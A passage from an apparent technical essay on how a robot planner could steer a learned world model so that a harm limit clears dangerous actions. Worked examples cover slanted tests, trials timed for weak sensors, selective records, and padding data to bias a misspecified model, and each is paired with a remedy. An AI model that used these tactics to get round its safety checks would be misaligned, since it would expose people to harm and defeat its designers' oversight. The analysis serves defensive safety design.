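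Avoidance can do nearly as much damage as steering. The best slanted test lets through 3.7 weak ramps per 100 when the prior is 30%, and avoidance lets through 3 per 100 when the prior is 3%. A perfect test would catch them all, but the limit gives the planner no reason to order one, even if it is free, so someone else would have to require it.

A different kind of constraint could give the planner a reason to learn the truth about the ramp. Suppose the designers imposed a penalty proportional to predicted harm and let the planner use the ramp whenever the benefit exceeded the penalty. The planner's payoff would then fall in a straight line as predicted harm rose, until it reached zero and stayed there. This payoff is convex, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the fullest information is best in that case. It would keep the planner from being penalized for imaginary risks or using the ramp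 when the penalty was too high. The drawback is that a large enough benefit could justify any risk, which a harm limit is meant to prevent.

### Who decides when to stop

In practice, evidence usually arrives gradually and takes resources to collect. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an informer, such as a drug company, that gathers evidence until an evaluator, such as a regulator, approves its product. The evidence drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad, with random noise. The informer pays for the research and publishes all the results. It profits from any approval, while the evaluator gains from approval if the product is good and loses if it is bad.

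In equilibrium the informer continues while the shared belief stays between two thresholds. At the upper one it gets approval, and at the lower one it gives up because further research is no longer worth the cost. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control:

- The informer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. It stops as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve.
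- The evaluator can ask for more research. It holds out for stronger evidence, which it does not pay for, and the informer gives up sooner after bad news.
- The evaluator can commit to a standard in advance. It chooses one between the other two, because a slightly easier target keeps the informer working.

As research costs and impatience approach zero, the informer with a single request does as well as the prosecutor who can design any investigation. So a planner can approach the ceiling with an ordinary sensor, if the sensor supplies evidence in small steps using few resources and the planner chooses when to stop. A harm limit that clears an action as soon as its predicted harm falls to 5% lets the planner make that choice.

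The designers could take it back by fixing the number of tests in advance. The results below are for 100 ramps, 30 of them weak, and scans with independent errors.

| Stopping rule | Sound ramps cleared (of 70) | Weak ramps cleared (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| One scan | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| Planner stops when cleared, three scans at most | 68.7 | 3.3 |
| Always three scans, limit applied at the end | 68.0 | 0.8 |
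| Planner stops when cleared, no maximum | 70.0 | 3.3 |

Requiring all three scans loses less than one sound ramp and removes about three-quarters of the weak ones that a planner allowed at most three scans would get through. The learner's posteriors are correct in every row, but the stopping rule can still affect what a Bayesian should do, as the title of *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) indicates.

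Henry and Ottaviani do find that total welfare, which includes the informer's profit, can be higher when the informer stays in control with the single request. This can happen when research or delay is expensive, because a demanding evaluator then makes the informer abandon too many good products. But the evaluator never does worse with the power to ask for more, and can do better still by committing in advance. Designers who give little weight to the planner's time savings are in a similar position to the evaluator, though they too lose something if the robot gives up on a sound ramp.

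### Checking against cautious hypotheses

The limits so far use predicted harm averaged over all hypotheses, so a probable hypothesis that predicts little harm can keep the average low even when another predicts serious harm. As another defence, Bengio and colleagues propose testing an action against the plausible hypothesis that predicts the most harm. They compare this to consulting a committee of experts when one unknown member is right. A majority vote could go against that member, but if even the most worried member considers an action safe enough, then the member who is right does too, and the action is safe enough.

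The rule for choosing plausible hypotheses ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The guardrail rejects any action for which some remaining hypothesis predicts a probability of harm above the limit. If α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it stays, the highest predicted probability of harm in the set is at least as high as the true one.

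One silent minute satisfies the ordinary limit for the side passage. But under the rule with α = 5%, *busy* stays in the plausible set because its probability is still 20%. It predicts a 20% chance of harm, so the guardrail keeps the passage shut. If the minutes are independent, the planner would need three silent ones in a row to lower the probability of *busy* to 3.4% and remove it from the set. However long the planner listened, the chance of opening a passage that really was busy would be at most 7.9%, compared with a bound of 50% under the averaged limit.

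Data can eliminate a cautious hypothesis only if it predicts them less well than its rivals do. Uneventful trips along the main corridor cannot eliminate *busy*, because *busy* and *quiet* make the same predictions about the corridor. A planner trying to defeat the rule would have to look for observations that the two hypotheses predict differently and that are likely to favour *quiet*. If the passage is busy, observations that distinguish the two usually favour *busy*.

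The rule is weaker when the learner splits a danger across many hypotheses. Suppose it replaces *busy* with 20 possible forklift timetables, each with a probability of 2%, while *quiet* keeps its 60%. With α = 5%, a timetable would need at least 3.1% to stay in the set, so all 20 drop out and the guardrail allows the crossing. Yet average predicted harm is still 8%, and the ordinary limit would forbid it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires α to be well below the true timetable's 2% prior. But designers who don't know how finely the learner divides its hypotheses can't easily tell which α is small enough. A planner could also benefit from an honest test that rules out the only timetable probable enough to stay in the set, even if the many less probable ones still add up to a serious risk.

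Faulty records of harm can also remove the right hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis about when harm occurs with one about when the system records harm. While the recorder works, the two make identical predictions and their relative probability doesn't change. If an injury goes unrecorded, the hypothesis about actual harm becomes less probable relative to the one about records, perhaps dramatically. If α is small enough, both are very likely to remain in the set until the first failure. If the hypothesis about actual harm also counts tampering with the recorder as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering.

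A later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), has a guardrail that withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with not releasing it. The guardrail measures the harm added by the output instead of the total risk, but it still applies a cutoff, so a planner could benefit from choosing evidence that keeps the measured increase just below the cutoff.

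Bengio and colleagues tried their rule in a simulated game with ten levers. The agent learned from each reward which levers tended to give more, but a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games for each setting, a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. An α close to 1 rejected few actions and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the rule performed much like a limit on average predicted harm, sometimes with lower rewards and more explosions. The agent favoured levers with high expected rewards, regardless of their effect on the learner, so the game tested the guardrail only against ordinary exploration, not steering.

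## Models of a planner that knows more than the learner

The ceiling on clearance comes from the learner's own probabilities, so a planner with better information can beat it in expectation. The planner might have a camera feed that never enters the log, or its route-proposing network might have learned about forklifts in another warehouse. Such a planner "knows more" only in the sense that its actions depend on information missing from the learner's record.

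Gaps in the record can also mislead the learner. Sensors may miss some of the harm, some results may never reach the learner, or the learner may mistake the planner's actions for those of someone better informed. The models below show how far such gaps can shift a world model and loosen a harm limit.

### A test for the wrong harm

Suppose the learner gives a storage bay a 90% probability of being safe, a 4% probability of a subtle harm (leaking fumes) and a 6% probability of an obvious one (a loose shelf). Either harm would certainly injure someone, so the predicted probability of injury is 10%, and a 5% limit keeps the robot out. The planner orders a check that always finds loose shelves. If the check finds none, the probability of fumes becomes 0.04 / 0.94 = 4.3%, which is below the limit, so the robot may enter.

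The learner gave the check a 6% chance of raising predicted harm to 100% and a 94% chance of lowering it to 4.3%, which averages to the current prediction of 10%, as it should. But a planner that knows about the fumes also knows that the shelves will pass, so it is certain that the check will lower predicted harm from 10% to 4.3%.

The earlier bound on clearing harmful actions doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the average over all harms. With these numbers, the bound allows at most 47% of harmful bays to be cleared. The shelf check clears 40%, because it clears every bay with fumes and none with a loose shelf. The check provides no evidence to distinguish bays with fumes from safe ones, so the odds of fumes to safety stay at 4 to 90.

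Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, model a sender and a receiver with different priors. The sender chooses the test, and the receiver acts on the result. Each expects their own posterior to equal their prior on average, but the sender can expect the receiver's posterior to differ, on average, from the receiver's prior.

In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose value is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. His probabilities for the three values are 10%, 40% and 50%, so his effort starts at 1.7. The politician's are 85%, 10% and 5%, which give an expected value of 1.1, so she would expect a full evaluation to reduce his effort. Instead she commissions a study that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. She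 thinks there is a 90% chance that the value isn't 1.5, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He thinks the chance is 60%, so he expects an average of 1.7, the same as his starting effort.

Alonso and Câmara also show how to convert one party's posterior into the other's. With p for priors, q for posteriors, S for the sender and R for the receiver,

q_R(θ) = q_S(θ) × r(θ) ÷ [sum over every state θ′ of q_S(θ′) × r(θ′)], where r(θ) = p_R(θ) ÷ p_S(θ)

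The test does not appear in the formula. Disagreement therefore gives the sender no new ways to move the receiver's beliefs, but it changes how likely the sender thinks each move is. Suppose the planner's probabilities for the bay are 1% safe, 98% fumes and 1% loose shelf. The planner then thinks the shelf check has a 99% chance of opening the bay, and expects the learner's predicted harm to average 5.2% afterwards instead of 10%.

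This kind of gain usually needs at least three states, because with only two, any result that makes one party more worried also makes the other more worried. Alonso and Câmara prove that with three or more states, if the receiver responds smoothly to an average such as predicted harm, then for almost every pair of priors some test benefits the sender, even when the sender and receiver have directly opposed interests.

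That weakens the case for replacing the harm limit with a penalty proportional to predicted harm. When the planner and the learner shared beliefs, the fullest information was best for the planner under such a penalty. But a planner that knows about the fumes would be worse off after a full inspection, because it would raise predicted harm to 100%, and better off after the shelf check.

The model assumes that the sender and receiver openly disagree and that the sender has no private information. Alonso and Câmara point out that a receiver may not realise that the sender has private information, and the sender then picks a test just as if the two openly disagreed. A learner that ignores why the planner chose a test is in the same position as that receiver, so the model can apply even to a planner with its own camera.

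### Reading the choice of test as evidence

A more suspicious learner could account for the planner's choice to check the shelves and not the air. Suppose a full inspection was also available, and the planner orders the shelf check alone whenever it knows of fumes, but in only half of safe bays. A clean shelf check then has weight 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 under safe and 0.04 under fumes. The probability of fumes is 8.2%, so the bay stays shut. The probability that the planner chooses a given check cancels out of Bayes' rule when the planner works from the shared record, but it has to stay in here because the planner knows more than the learner.

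The correction depends on the planner behaving differently in safe bays. If it orders the shelf check alone in 85% of them, predicted harm returns to just under 5%. If it always does so, its choice carries no information.

The cost of tests partly determines whether a sender's choice of test reveals what it knows. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, reviews work by Hedlund in which tests are free and senders with better private news prefer more informative ones. A planner that knew a bay was safe would then prefer the full inspection, and ordering only the shelf check would look suspicious. Jiang adds costs that depend on the result. If good news is not much costlier to produce than bad news, each type of sender picks a different test, so the choice reveals what the sender knows. Nearly every type also runs a more informative test than it would if its information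 were public, to deter less confident senders from imitating it.

If good news takes enough work to obtain, senders with different information may all pick the same test. In some of these equilibria, the receiver learns less than it would from a sender with no private information. Safety inspections may well fit this case, because an inspector can stop at the first crack but has to check the whole ramp to report that there are none.

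Testing costs can also protect the evaluator. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) consider a company that pays C to run a trial and earns R if a regulator approves its product. The trial passes an ineffective product with probability at most τ. If the company runs a trial only when it expects to at least break even, then by its own beliefs an approved product has at most a τR/C chance of being ineffective. The regulator doesn't need a prior, because the company's willingness to pay is itself evidence.

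If a test takes the planner one minute and clearance is worth ten minutes to it, a test that passes harmful bays at most 0.5% of the time keeps the probability of harm after clearance at or below 5%. But the 0.5% limit has to hold for every kind of harm. The shelf check passes every bay with fumes, so its τ is 100% and the bound is useless. The bound is also useless if testing takes the planner no time, and it weakens as the reward grows. Bates and colleagues calculate that US approval standards are stricter than necessary for drugs that would earn $1 billion to $10 billion, but too weak for those that would earn $100 billion, because companies could then profit from trying drugs that probably don't work.

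The simplest remedy is to stop the planner from choosing the test, or to require a clean result for every harm that could breach the limit, alone or combined with others. Bengio and colleagues' cautious rule would also help if its threshold α were low enough. With α at 1%, the fumes hypothesis would remain plausible and the bay would stay shut, but at 5% the rule would exclude that hypothesis.

Designers may not know which tests the planner could have run. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) analyses a receiver in that position, who commits to a minimum standard of evidence and a quota of approvals. Once a test is good enough to fill the quota, a more slanted one gets the sender no more approvals. For the warehouse, this would mean capping the share of bays that the limit can clear, even though safe bays would sometimes be rejected.

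### Harm that goes unrecorded

The planner can also look for harm where the sensors are poor. Suppose the designers let a padded robot make slow trial crossings of a passage and count each bump into a person as a harm. Bumps occur on 20% of crossings, day and night. The cameras detect 90% of bumps by day but only 10% at night, and the learner assumes they always detect 90%.

| Trials | Bumps per 100 crossings | Recorded | Learner's estimate |
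|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 20 | 18 | 20% |
| Half and half | 20 | 10 | 11.1% |
| At night | 20 | 2 | 2.2% |

A planner that schedules about 85% of the trials at night gets the estimate below 5%. Although every record is true, more trials only make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

Allowing for uncertainty about the detection rate would make the learner less confident, but it would not reveal the true harm rate. A harm rate of 20% with 10% detection and a harm rate of 2.2% with 90% detection both predict about two recorded bumps per 100 night crossings. Night trials alone can't distinguish them, so their relative odds stay where the prior put them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves a similar result, that the number of incidents city residents report doesn't determine how readily they report them.

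Patterns over time sometimes help in estimating how many events went unrecorded. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) finds that the share of cases reported generally cannot be estimated from a series of disease counts, because models with different shares fit almost equally well. In the epidemic model in *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025), however, missing cases change the statistical properties of the series enough to identify the reporting rate, and an analyst who ignores them underestimates how fast the disease spreads. But infections cause further infections, which gives the series a structure that independent bumps in a passage would lack.

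Detection rates in real monitoring can be nearly as low as 10%. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that those systems captured an estimated 14% of the harm that Medicare patients experienced. A later HHS OIG review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted other kinds of hospital surveillance and still found that hospitals missed half of the events.

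The remedy is a second source of information about detection. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows that estimating the defect rate separately from the detection rate requires counts from two independent inspectors rather than one. Suppose 1,000 night crossings produce 200 bumps. The camera catches 20 of them, and a pressure sensor catches 100, including 10 that the camera also caught. The camera caught 10 of the sensor's 100, which suggests that it detects 10% of bumps, so its 20 records imply 200 bumps in total.

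The calculation is reliable only if the two devices miss bumps independently. If both mainly detect hard bumps, and all 20 of the camera's bumps are among the sensor's 100, it estimates that the camera detects 20% of bumps and that there are only 100 in total.

The designers could instead stage some bumps and count how many the camera records. This resembles a remedy in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which supplements partial counts with either some complete counts or an informative prior on the reporting rate. According to the paper, its method cannot automatically tell whether a given factor affects the number of events or only the reporting of them. Without outside information, a drop in recorded bumps at night could mean either that fewer happened or that the camera missed more of them. The designers would have to stage bumps at the times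 and places the planner uses, since a test at noon would confirm the 90% figure.

### Records chosen for their results

In the earlier example, the robot's software recorded two minutes of sound and forwarded one, choosing a silent minute if there was one. The learner went wrong because it didn't know about the other minute. A learner that knows how many minutes were recorded can correct for the selection, and may even learn more from a selected minute than from a random one.

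*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random measurement with one who sees the highest of k measurements and knows k. Each measurement is the true value plus random noise. A sender who wants the evaluator to think the value is high naturally sends the highest measurement, and the evaluator expects this.

The effect depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose a safe passage has a true score one unit higher than an unsafe one, the two are equally likely, and both mistakes are equally bad. If the evaluator sets the best cutoff for each case, the shares of correct decisions are as follows.

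| Noise, with a scale of one unit | One random score | Best of 2 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69% | 73% | 81% |
| Gumbel | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Exponential | 82% | 73% | 69% |

Normal noise rarely produces very high values, so the best of ten scores tends to fall in a narrow range, and a difference of one unit stands out. Exponential noise only ever adds to the score. A low score therefore proves that the passage is unsafe, and selection hides exactly those scores. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as floods, lies between the two. If F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)) is the chance that the noise is at most x, the chance that all k draws are at most x is

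F(x)^k = exp(−k × e^(−x)) = F(x − log k)

Under Gumbel noise, selecting the best of k draws raises every score by log k, which the evaluator subtracts. If F is the noise's cumulative distribution function, taking the best of more draws always helps the evaluator when log(−log F) curves downwards and always harms it when log(−log F) curves upwards. For Gumbel noise, log(−log F) is a straight line. As k grows without limit, the evaluator would learn the truth under normal noise, but under exponential noise it would fall to 68%, the same figure as under Gumbel noise.

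These benefits depend on the evaluator anticipating the selection. With normal noise and a cutoff set for a single random score, the evaluator clears 31% of unsafe passages. If the sender secretly picks the better of two scores, that rises to 52%. The evaluator also clears more safe passages, and the two changes cancel exactly if a wrong clearance is as bad as a wrong refusal. They wouldn't cancel under a 5% harm limit, which treats a wrong clearance as 19 times as bad. If the sender secretly picks the best of ten, the evaluator clears more than 97% of unsafe passages.

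An evaluator who is slightly unsure of k can still benefit from selection, but Di Tillio and colleagues say that greater uncertainty tends to do harm, and they leave its exact effect open. Under normal noise, reporting the highest of a known number of measurements makes the reported measurement more informative, whereas discarding every measurement below a fixed threshold makes the remaining ones less informative.

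If the planner may send as many records as it likes, a learner that knows how many exist can assume the worst about any that are missing. The planner then does best to send everything except the worst record, which the learner can infer. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if the planner can run tests without the learner knowing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who runs one public experiment and then further private ones, each of which the receiver sees only if the sender discloses its outcome. A learner in that position can't tell a missing record from a test that was never run. Designers could prevent this by having the sensors number each recording before the planner can see the result.

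### The planner's actions misread as evidence

In the earlier example, the learner treated the robot's decision to enter the side passage as if a human driver had made it, and so became too confident that the passage was quiet. The same mistake can let a robot into any area that people used to check before entering. Suppose human operators, who could see inside, entered 90% of the safe areas and 10% of the unsafe ones, and that entering an unsafe area harms someone 20% of the time. The learner assigns a new area a 50% chance of being safe, so it predicts a 10% chance of harm. If the planner, which cannot see inside, decides to enter, a naive learner treats that decision as a human operator's. It raises the probability that the area is safe to 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%, lowers the predicted chance of harm to 2%, and lets the robot in.

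Ortega and colleagues call this kind of error a self-delusion. Their remedy treats the planner's action as an intervention, written do(a), meaning an action that someone sets from outside, without regard to its usual causes. For a hidden condition θ, an action a and a later observation o, the two updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The intervention drops the middle factor, which here is the operators' 90% or 10%, and keeps whatever the robot observes after entering.

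Later observations may not correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. One arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model came from an expert who pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the program treated its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplied by six the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any given other arm, was the best. A failure to pay out should divide those odds by three, so even a losing pull doubled them. In two of the three runs shown, the program settled mainly on a wrong arm. In all three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best one. The runs illustrate the mechanism, but there are too few to estimate how often it would occur.

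World models can learn the same error from logs without explicit reasoning about who acted. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) examines models, such as the one in DeepMind's planning system MuZero, that predict the results of a series of actions without modelling everything the agent sees along the way. In the paper's example, an agent in a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging gives a reward of 1 with the teddy and −0.5 with the grizzly, and running away gives 0. The agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, so a model given only the actions learns that going to the forest and then hugging earns nearly 1. Committing to a hug in advance would earn 0.25 on average. An agent planning with this model would go to the forest even if it could earn 0.6 by staying at home, although the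 best policy in the forest averages only 0.5.

In the warehouse, a model fitted to the operators' log would predict harm on 2% of entries, because the operators looked before entering. A planner that enters without looking would cause harm on 10%. More data from the same operators would not close that gap.

Rezende and colleagues correct this bias by adding to the model a recorded variable through which everything the agent knew influenced its action. If the log records what each operator saw, the learner can estimate harm separately for areas that looked safe (0%) and areas that looked unsafe (20%), then weight these estimates by how common each kind of area is, which gives 10%. The method requires that operators entered some areas of each kind. If they had never entered areas that looked unsafe, the log would contain no data on the harm there.

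Designers can record such a variable for a planner they built, but they usually can't for people. Ortega and colleagues say that learning to imitate an expert from old recordings is an open problem when nobody logged what the expert knew, and that more recordings would not solve it. When the expert is still available, they propose asking what the expert would have done at each step and training the program on that answer instead of its own action. They also warn that retraining a model on a mixture of human and machine output can confirm its earlier mistakes. A warehouse log should therefore at least show whether a person or the planner chose each trip.

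Treating every planner action as an intervention is safe only if the learner has the information the planner acted on. Dropping the factor for the planner's choice was correct when the planner couldn't see inside, but it would discard the only sign of danger when the planner knew about the fumes. The designers could avoid guessing which case applies by logging the planner's inputs and having the learner use that log in its predictions. A summary, such as the planner's scores for each route, would be enough if its choice depends only on those scores.

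## Models in which no available hypothesis is true

A world model is misspecified if none of its available hypotheses matches the true world. The earlier guarantees about the true hypothesis then don't apply, and a planner can loosen its limit even when the log is complete, the sensors miss nothing and the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly. Most learned world models are probably misspecified to some degree, because they simplify.

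The evidence in this section is proofs and calculations about idealised learners. These bear on how a policy's choice of data changes the model and how far that change loosens a harm limit, but they can't show whether a real planner would choose its actions in order to loosen the limit.

### The best-fitting false hypothesis

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so a misspecified learner can become almost certain of a false one. It settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth on the data it receives. Berk proved this in 1966 for independent observations from a fixed source. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the result to data that depend on the agent's own actions, provided its behaviour settles down. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, then removed that condition. All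 of them measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With data from several situations, the learner ends up with the hypothesis θ that minimises

K(σ, θ) = sum over situations x of σ(x) × D(x, θ)

D(x, θ) = sum over outcomes y of Q(y | x) × ln[Q(y | x) ÷ Q_θ(y | x)]

Here x is a situation and the action taken in it, such as driving into a certain area, and y is what happens next. Q(y | x) is the true probability of that outcome, and Q_θ(y | x) is its probability under hypothesis θ. D(x, θ) is the divergence between these two distributions at x, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The weight σ(x) is the share of the data that comes from x. The planner's policy sets these weights, so it affects which false hypothesis fits the data best.

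Suppose the warehouse robot works in two areas. It bumps into someone on 1% of its trips in area A and 20% of its trips in area B, but the world model has only one number, θ, for the chance of a bump anywhere. If a share w of the data comes from B, then K = (1 − w) × D(A, θ) + w × D(B, θ). Write p for the overall share of trips with a bump. The slope of K is (1 − p)/(1 − θ) − p/θ, which is zero when θ = p. The fitted rate is therefore

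θ = 1% + 19% × w

Suppose too that the designers have approved area A separately, so the 5% limit decides only whether the robot may enter B.

| Share of trips in B | Fitted rate | Area B | Bumps in A per 1,000 trips | Bumps in B per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | open | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.9% | open | 9 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.8% | open | 8 | 40 |
| 30% | 6.7% | shut | 7 | 60 |
| 50% | 10.5% | shut | 5 | 100 |

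The fitted rate reaches the 5% limit when w is 4/19, or about 21%. If a planner makes 20% of its trips in B, the fitted rate settles at 4.8%, so in the long run the limit doesn't restrict trips there, even though the true rate in B is four times the limit. Early on, the planner would need a lower share to keep chance from pushing the fitted rate over the limit, because after 1,000 trips the fitted rate still typically differs from 4.8% by about 0.6 percentage points.

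The hypothesis the learner comes to favour can be wrong everywhere. Suppose the learner considers only rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, and 20% of the trips are in B. The 1% rate is exactly right in A, and the 20% rate is exactly right in B. After t trips, the odds between two hypotheses have typically shifted by a factor of about e^(t × the difference in K). After 100 trips, that favours 5% over 1% by about 45 to 1, and over 20% by about 16,000 to 1.

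The earlier bound on clearing harmful actions no longer holds either. B is always dangerous and, with the right mix of data, always open.

### Behaviour that settles and behaviour that cycles

The policy determines which hypothesis fits best, and the fitted hypothesis then affects the policy. Esponda and Pouzo call behaviour a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action is the best one given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs put all their probability on the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the beliefs must be correct.

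In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after each performance. The performances are independent, so a poor one is usually followed by a better one, whatever the instructor does. The instructor's model leaves out this regression to the mean. Since the instructor mostly criticises poor performances, criticism seems to help and praise seems to harm. The instructor ends up criticising even some above-average performances, and the resulting data continue to support the false belief.

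Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists in their setting, and that if behaviour settles, it settles at an equilibrium of this kind. (The second proof adds small random variations to payoffs, so that behaviour doesn't change abruptly when two actions are nearly tied.) They don't prove that behaviour settles. To show that learning can reach a given equilibrium, they have to let agents make mistakes that gradually disappear.

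Esponda and colleagues get further by tracking how often the agent takes each action. In their first example, an outcome has a 75% chance after one action and 25% after the other, but the agent thinks the outcome is equally likely after both. Each action produces data that make the other look better. The agent never stops switching between the actions, but the fraction of the time it takes each one converges to one half.

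The same thing happens in the warehouse if the planner enters B whenever the limit allows and uses A otherwise. Trips in A lower the fitted rate until the limit allows B, and trips in B then raise it until the limit rules B out again. The share of trips in B converges to 21% and the fitted rate to 5%. So the planner makes about a fifth of its trips in an area that the limit should have closed, even though its choices ignore their effect on the learner.

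Cycles can also persist. In another of their examples, each of three actions leads to beliefs that favour the next, as in rock-paper-scissors, and even the long-run share of each action keeps cycling. They prove that, under some technical conditions, beliefs can't cycle in this way if the model has a single parameter and one value of it fits best for each mix of data.

That result assumes that the learner keeps all its data. Suppose the developers retrain the warehouse model each month on only the previous month's trips. A month in A gives a fitted rate of 1%, so the planner spends the next month in B. That month gives a fitted rate of 20%, so the planner returns to A. Half of all trips are then in B, compared with 21% when the learner keeps everything.

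A different kind of error can lock a system into one behaviour. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash equilibrium to an AI system that can agree with its users or correct them. In the system's model, if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose users actually approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. A system that always agrees estimates θ at 60%, concludes that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects concludes that agreement would win approval only 20% of the time, and keeps correcting. Agreement looks better to the system whenever it makes up more than 75% of the data. If both true approval rates were below 50%, each action would make the other look better, and the system could alternate. Xu and colleagues report that tests on six families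 of language models fit their predictions, but the tests concern sycophancy, hallucination and deception, not harm limits.

Recent work narrows down which equilibria learning can reach when several exist. *Asymptotic Behavior* had already shown that learning converges to certain unstable equilibria with probability zero, and *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) finds the same in a model of beliefs about productivity. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that learning can converge only to a narrower class of Berk–Nash equilibria. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. When two equilibria are self-confirming, learning settles on one of them at random, and the paper derives the probability of each.

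For safety, knowing every action that could persist may be more useful. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) defines the largest set of actions in which each action is optimal under some belief that best fits data from actions in the set. Esponda and Pouzo show that this set contains every action the agent takes infinitely often, and they state in an earlier abstract that this holds whether or not behaviour converges. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if the whole set is safe. The single-rate warehouse model fails that standard because data from A justify entering B.

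### A planner that anticipates the learner

None of these agents deliberately steers its own learning. The same agent acts and learns, and it believes its own model. The agents in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* mostly maximise their immediate payoff. *Asymptotic Behavior* allows for patient agents, but even they would experiment only to learn something. An agent expects its posterior to equal its prior on average, so it can't plan to mislead itself.

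A separate planner can predict the learner's errors if it knows that A and B differ. It might also find by trial and error that trips in A tend to reopen B. The planner can now choose w deliberately, but the formula for the fitted rate still applies. Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs concentrate on the best fits under any policy that chooses actions based on the current belief, whatever the policy's purpose.

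One benefit is that the planner can save its permission for when it is most valuable. Suppose a route through B saves ten minutes on one delivery in five and one minute on the rest. A planner that takes B whenever it is open uses it on 21 of every 100 deliveries, regardless of the time saved, and saves about 59 minutes. A planner that enters B only when it saves ten minutes uses it on 20 deliveries and saves 200 minutes, with about the same number of bumps.

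Padding the data would do far more harm. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, all through B, and then drives 380 empty laps of A. Over those 480 trips it has about 20 bumps in B and 3.8 in A, so the fitted rate is just under 5% and the planner can still use B. Without the laps, the limit would allow only about 21 of the 100 deliveries to go through B, and there would be about 5 bumps a day instead of 24. The laps in A lower the estimated bump rate for B because the model cannot represent the difference between the two areas.

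This kind of steering might not happen, because the laps take time and energy, and hundreds of empty trips would look odd to anyone who read the log. Designers could also leave trips with no delivery out of the training data. But a planner could achieve much the same effect by choosing which deliveries to accept, and that would be harder to spot.

### Separate rates for each area

The most direct remedy is to give each area its own rate, θ_A and θ_B. The divergence then splits into two parts that the learner can minimise separately, so the fitted rates are 1% and 20% for any mix that includes both areas and do not depend on w. The learner can also correct a low estimate quickly. If it starts as though it had seen one bump in 50 trips in B, it predicts 2%. With a bump on every fifth trip, its prediction reaches the limit after ten more trips.

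This requires data from both areas. If the learner initially predicts 8% for B, the limit keeps the robot out. As with the side passage, the prediction then never changes, even if B is harmless.

The designers must also choose the right cases to estimate separately. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe a seller who estimates one chance of a sale at a low price and another at a high price. The seller's model ignores the fact that a sale yesterday makes a sale today more likely. Prices affect how often there was a sale the day before, so the estimates still depend on the seller's pricing. If the seller never charges the high price, no data can contradict a belief that nobody would pay it.

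Area B could have a similar hidden division, which would let the planner bias the model through its choice of hour rather than its choice of area. Suppose bumps occur on 38% of trips at shift change and 2% at other times, so the rate is 20% if half the trips fall at shift change. If the planner makes only 5% of its trips in B at shift change, the fitted rate for B is 3.8%. The planner can then drive through B at shift change, the most dangerous time, whenever the saving is large enough.

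Adding more divisions requires more data. To rule out a harm rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the robot needs 59 trips without a bump. Doing this for 200 combinations of place and time would take 11,800 trips, even if none ended in a bump. Searching the existing hypotheses more carefully does not replace adding divisions. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) gives a method that repeatedly narrows its search to promising parts of the parameter space. In the paper's numerical tests, the method converges to the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. In the warehouse, it would give a more precise estimate of the best single rate, but it would not separate the rates for different places and times.

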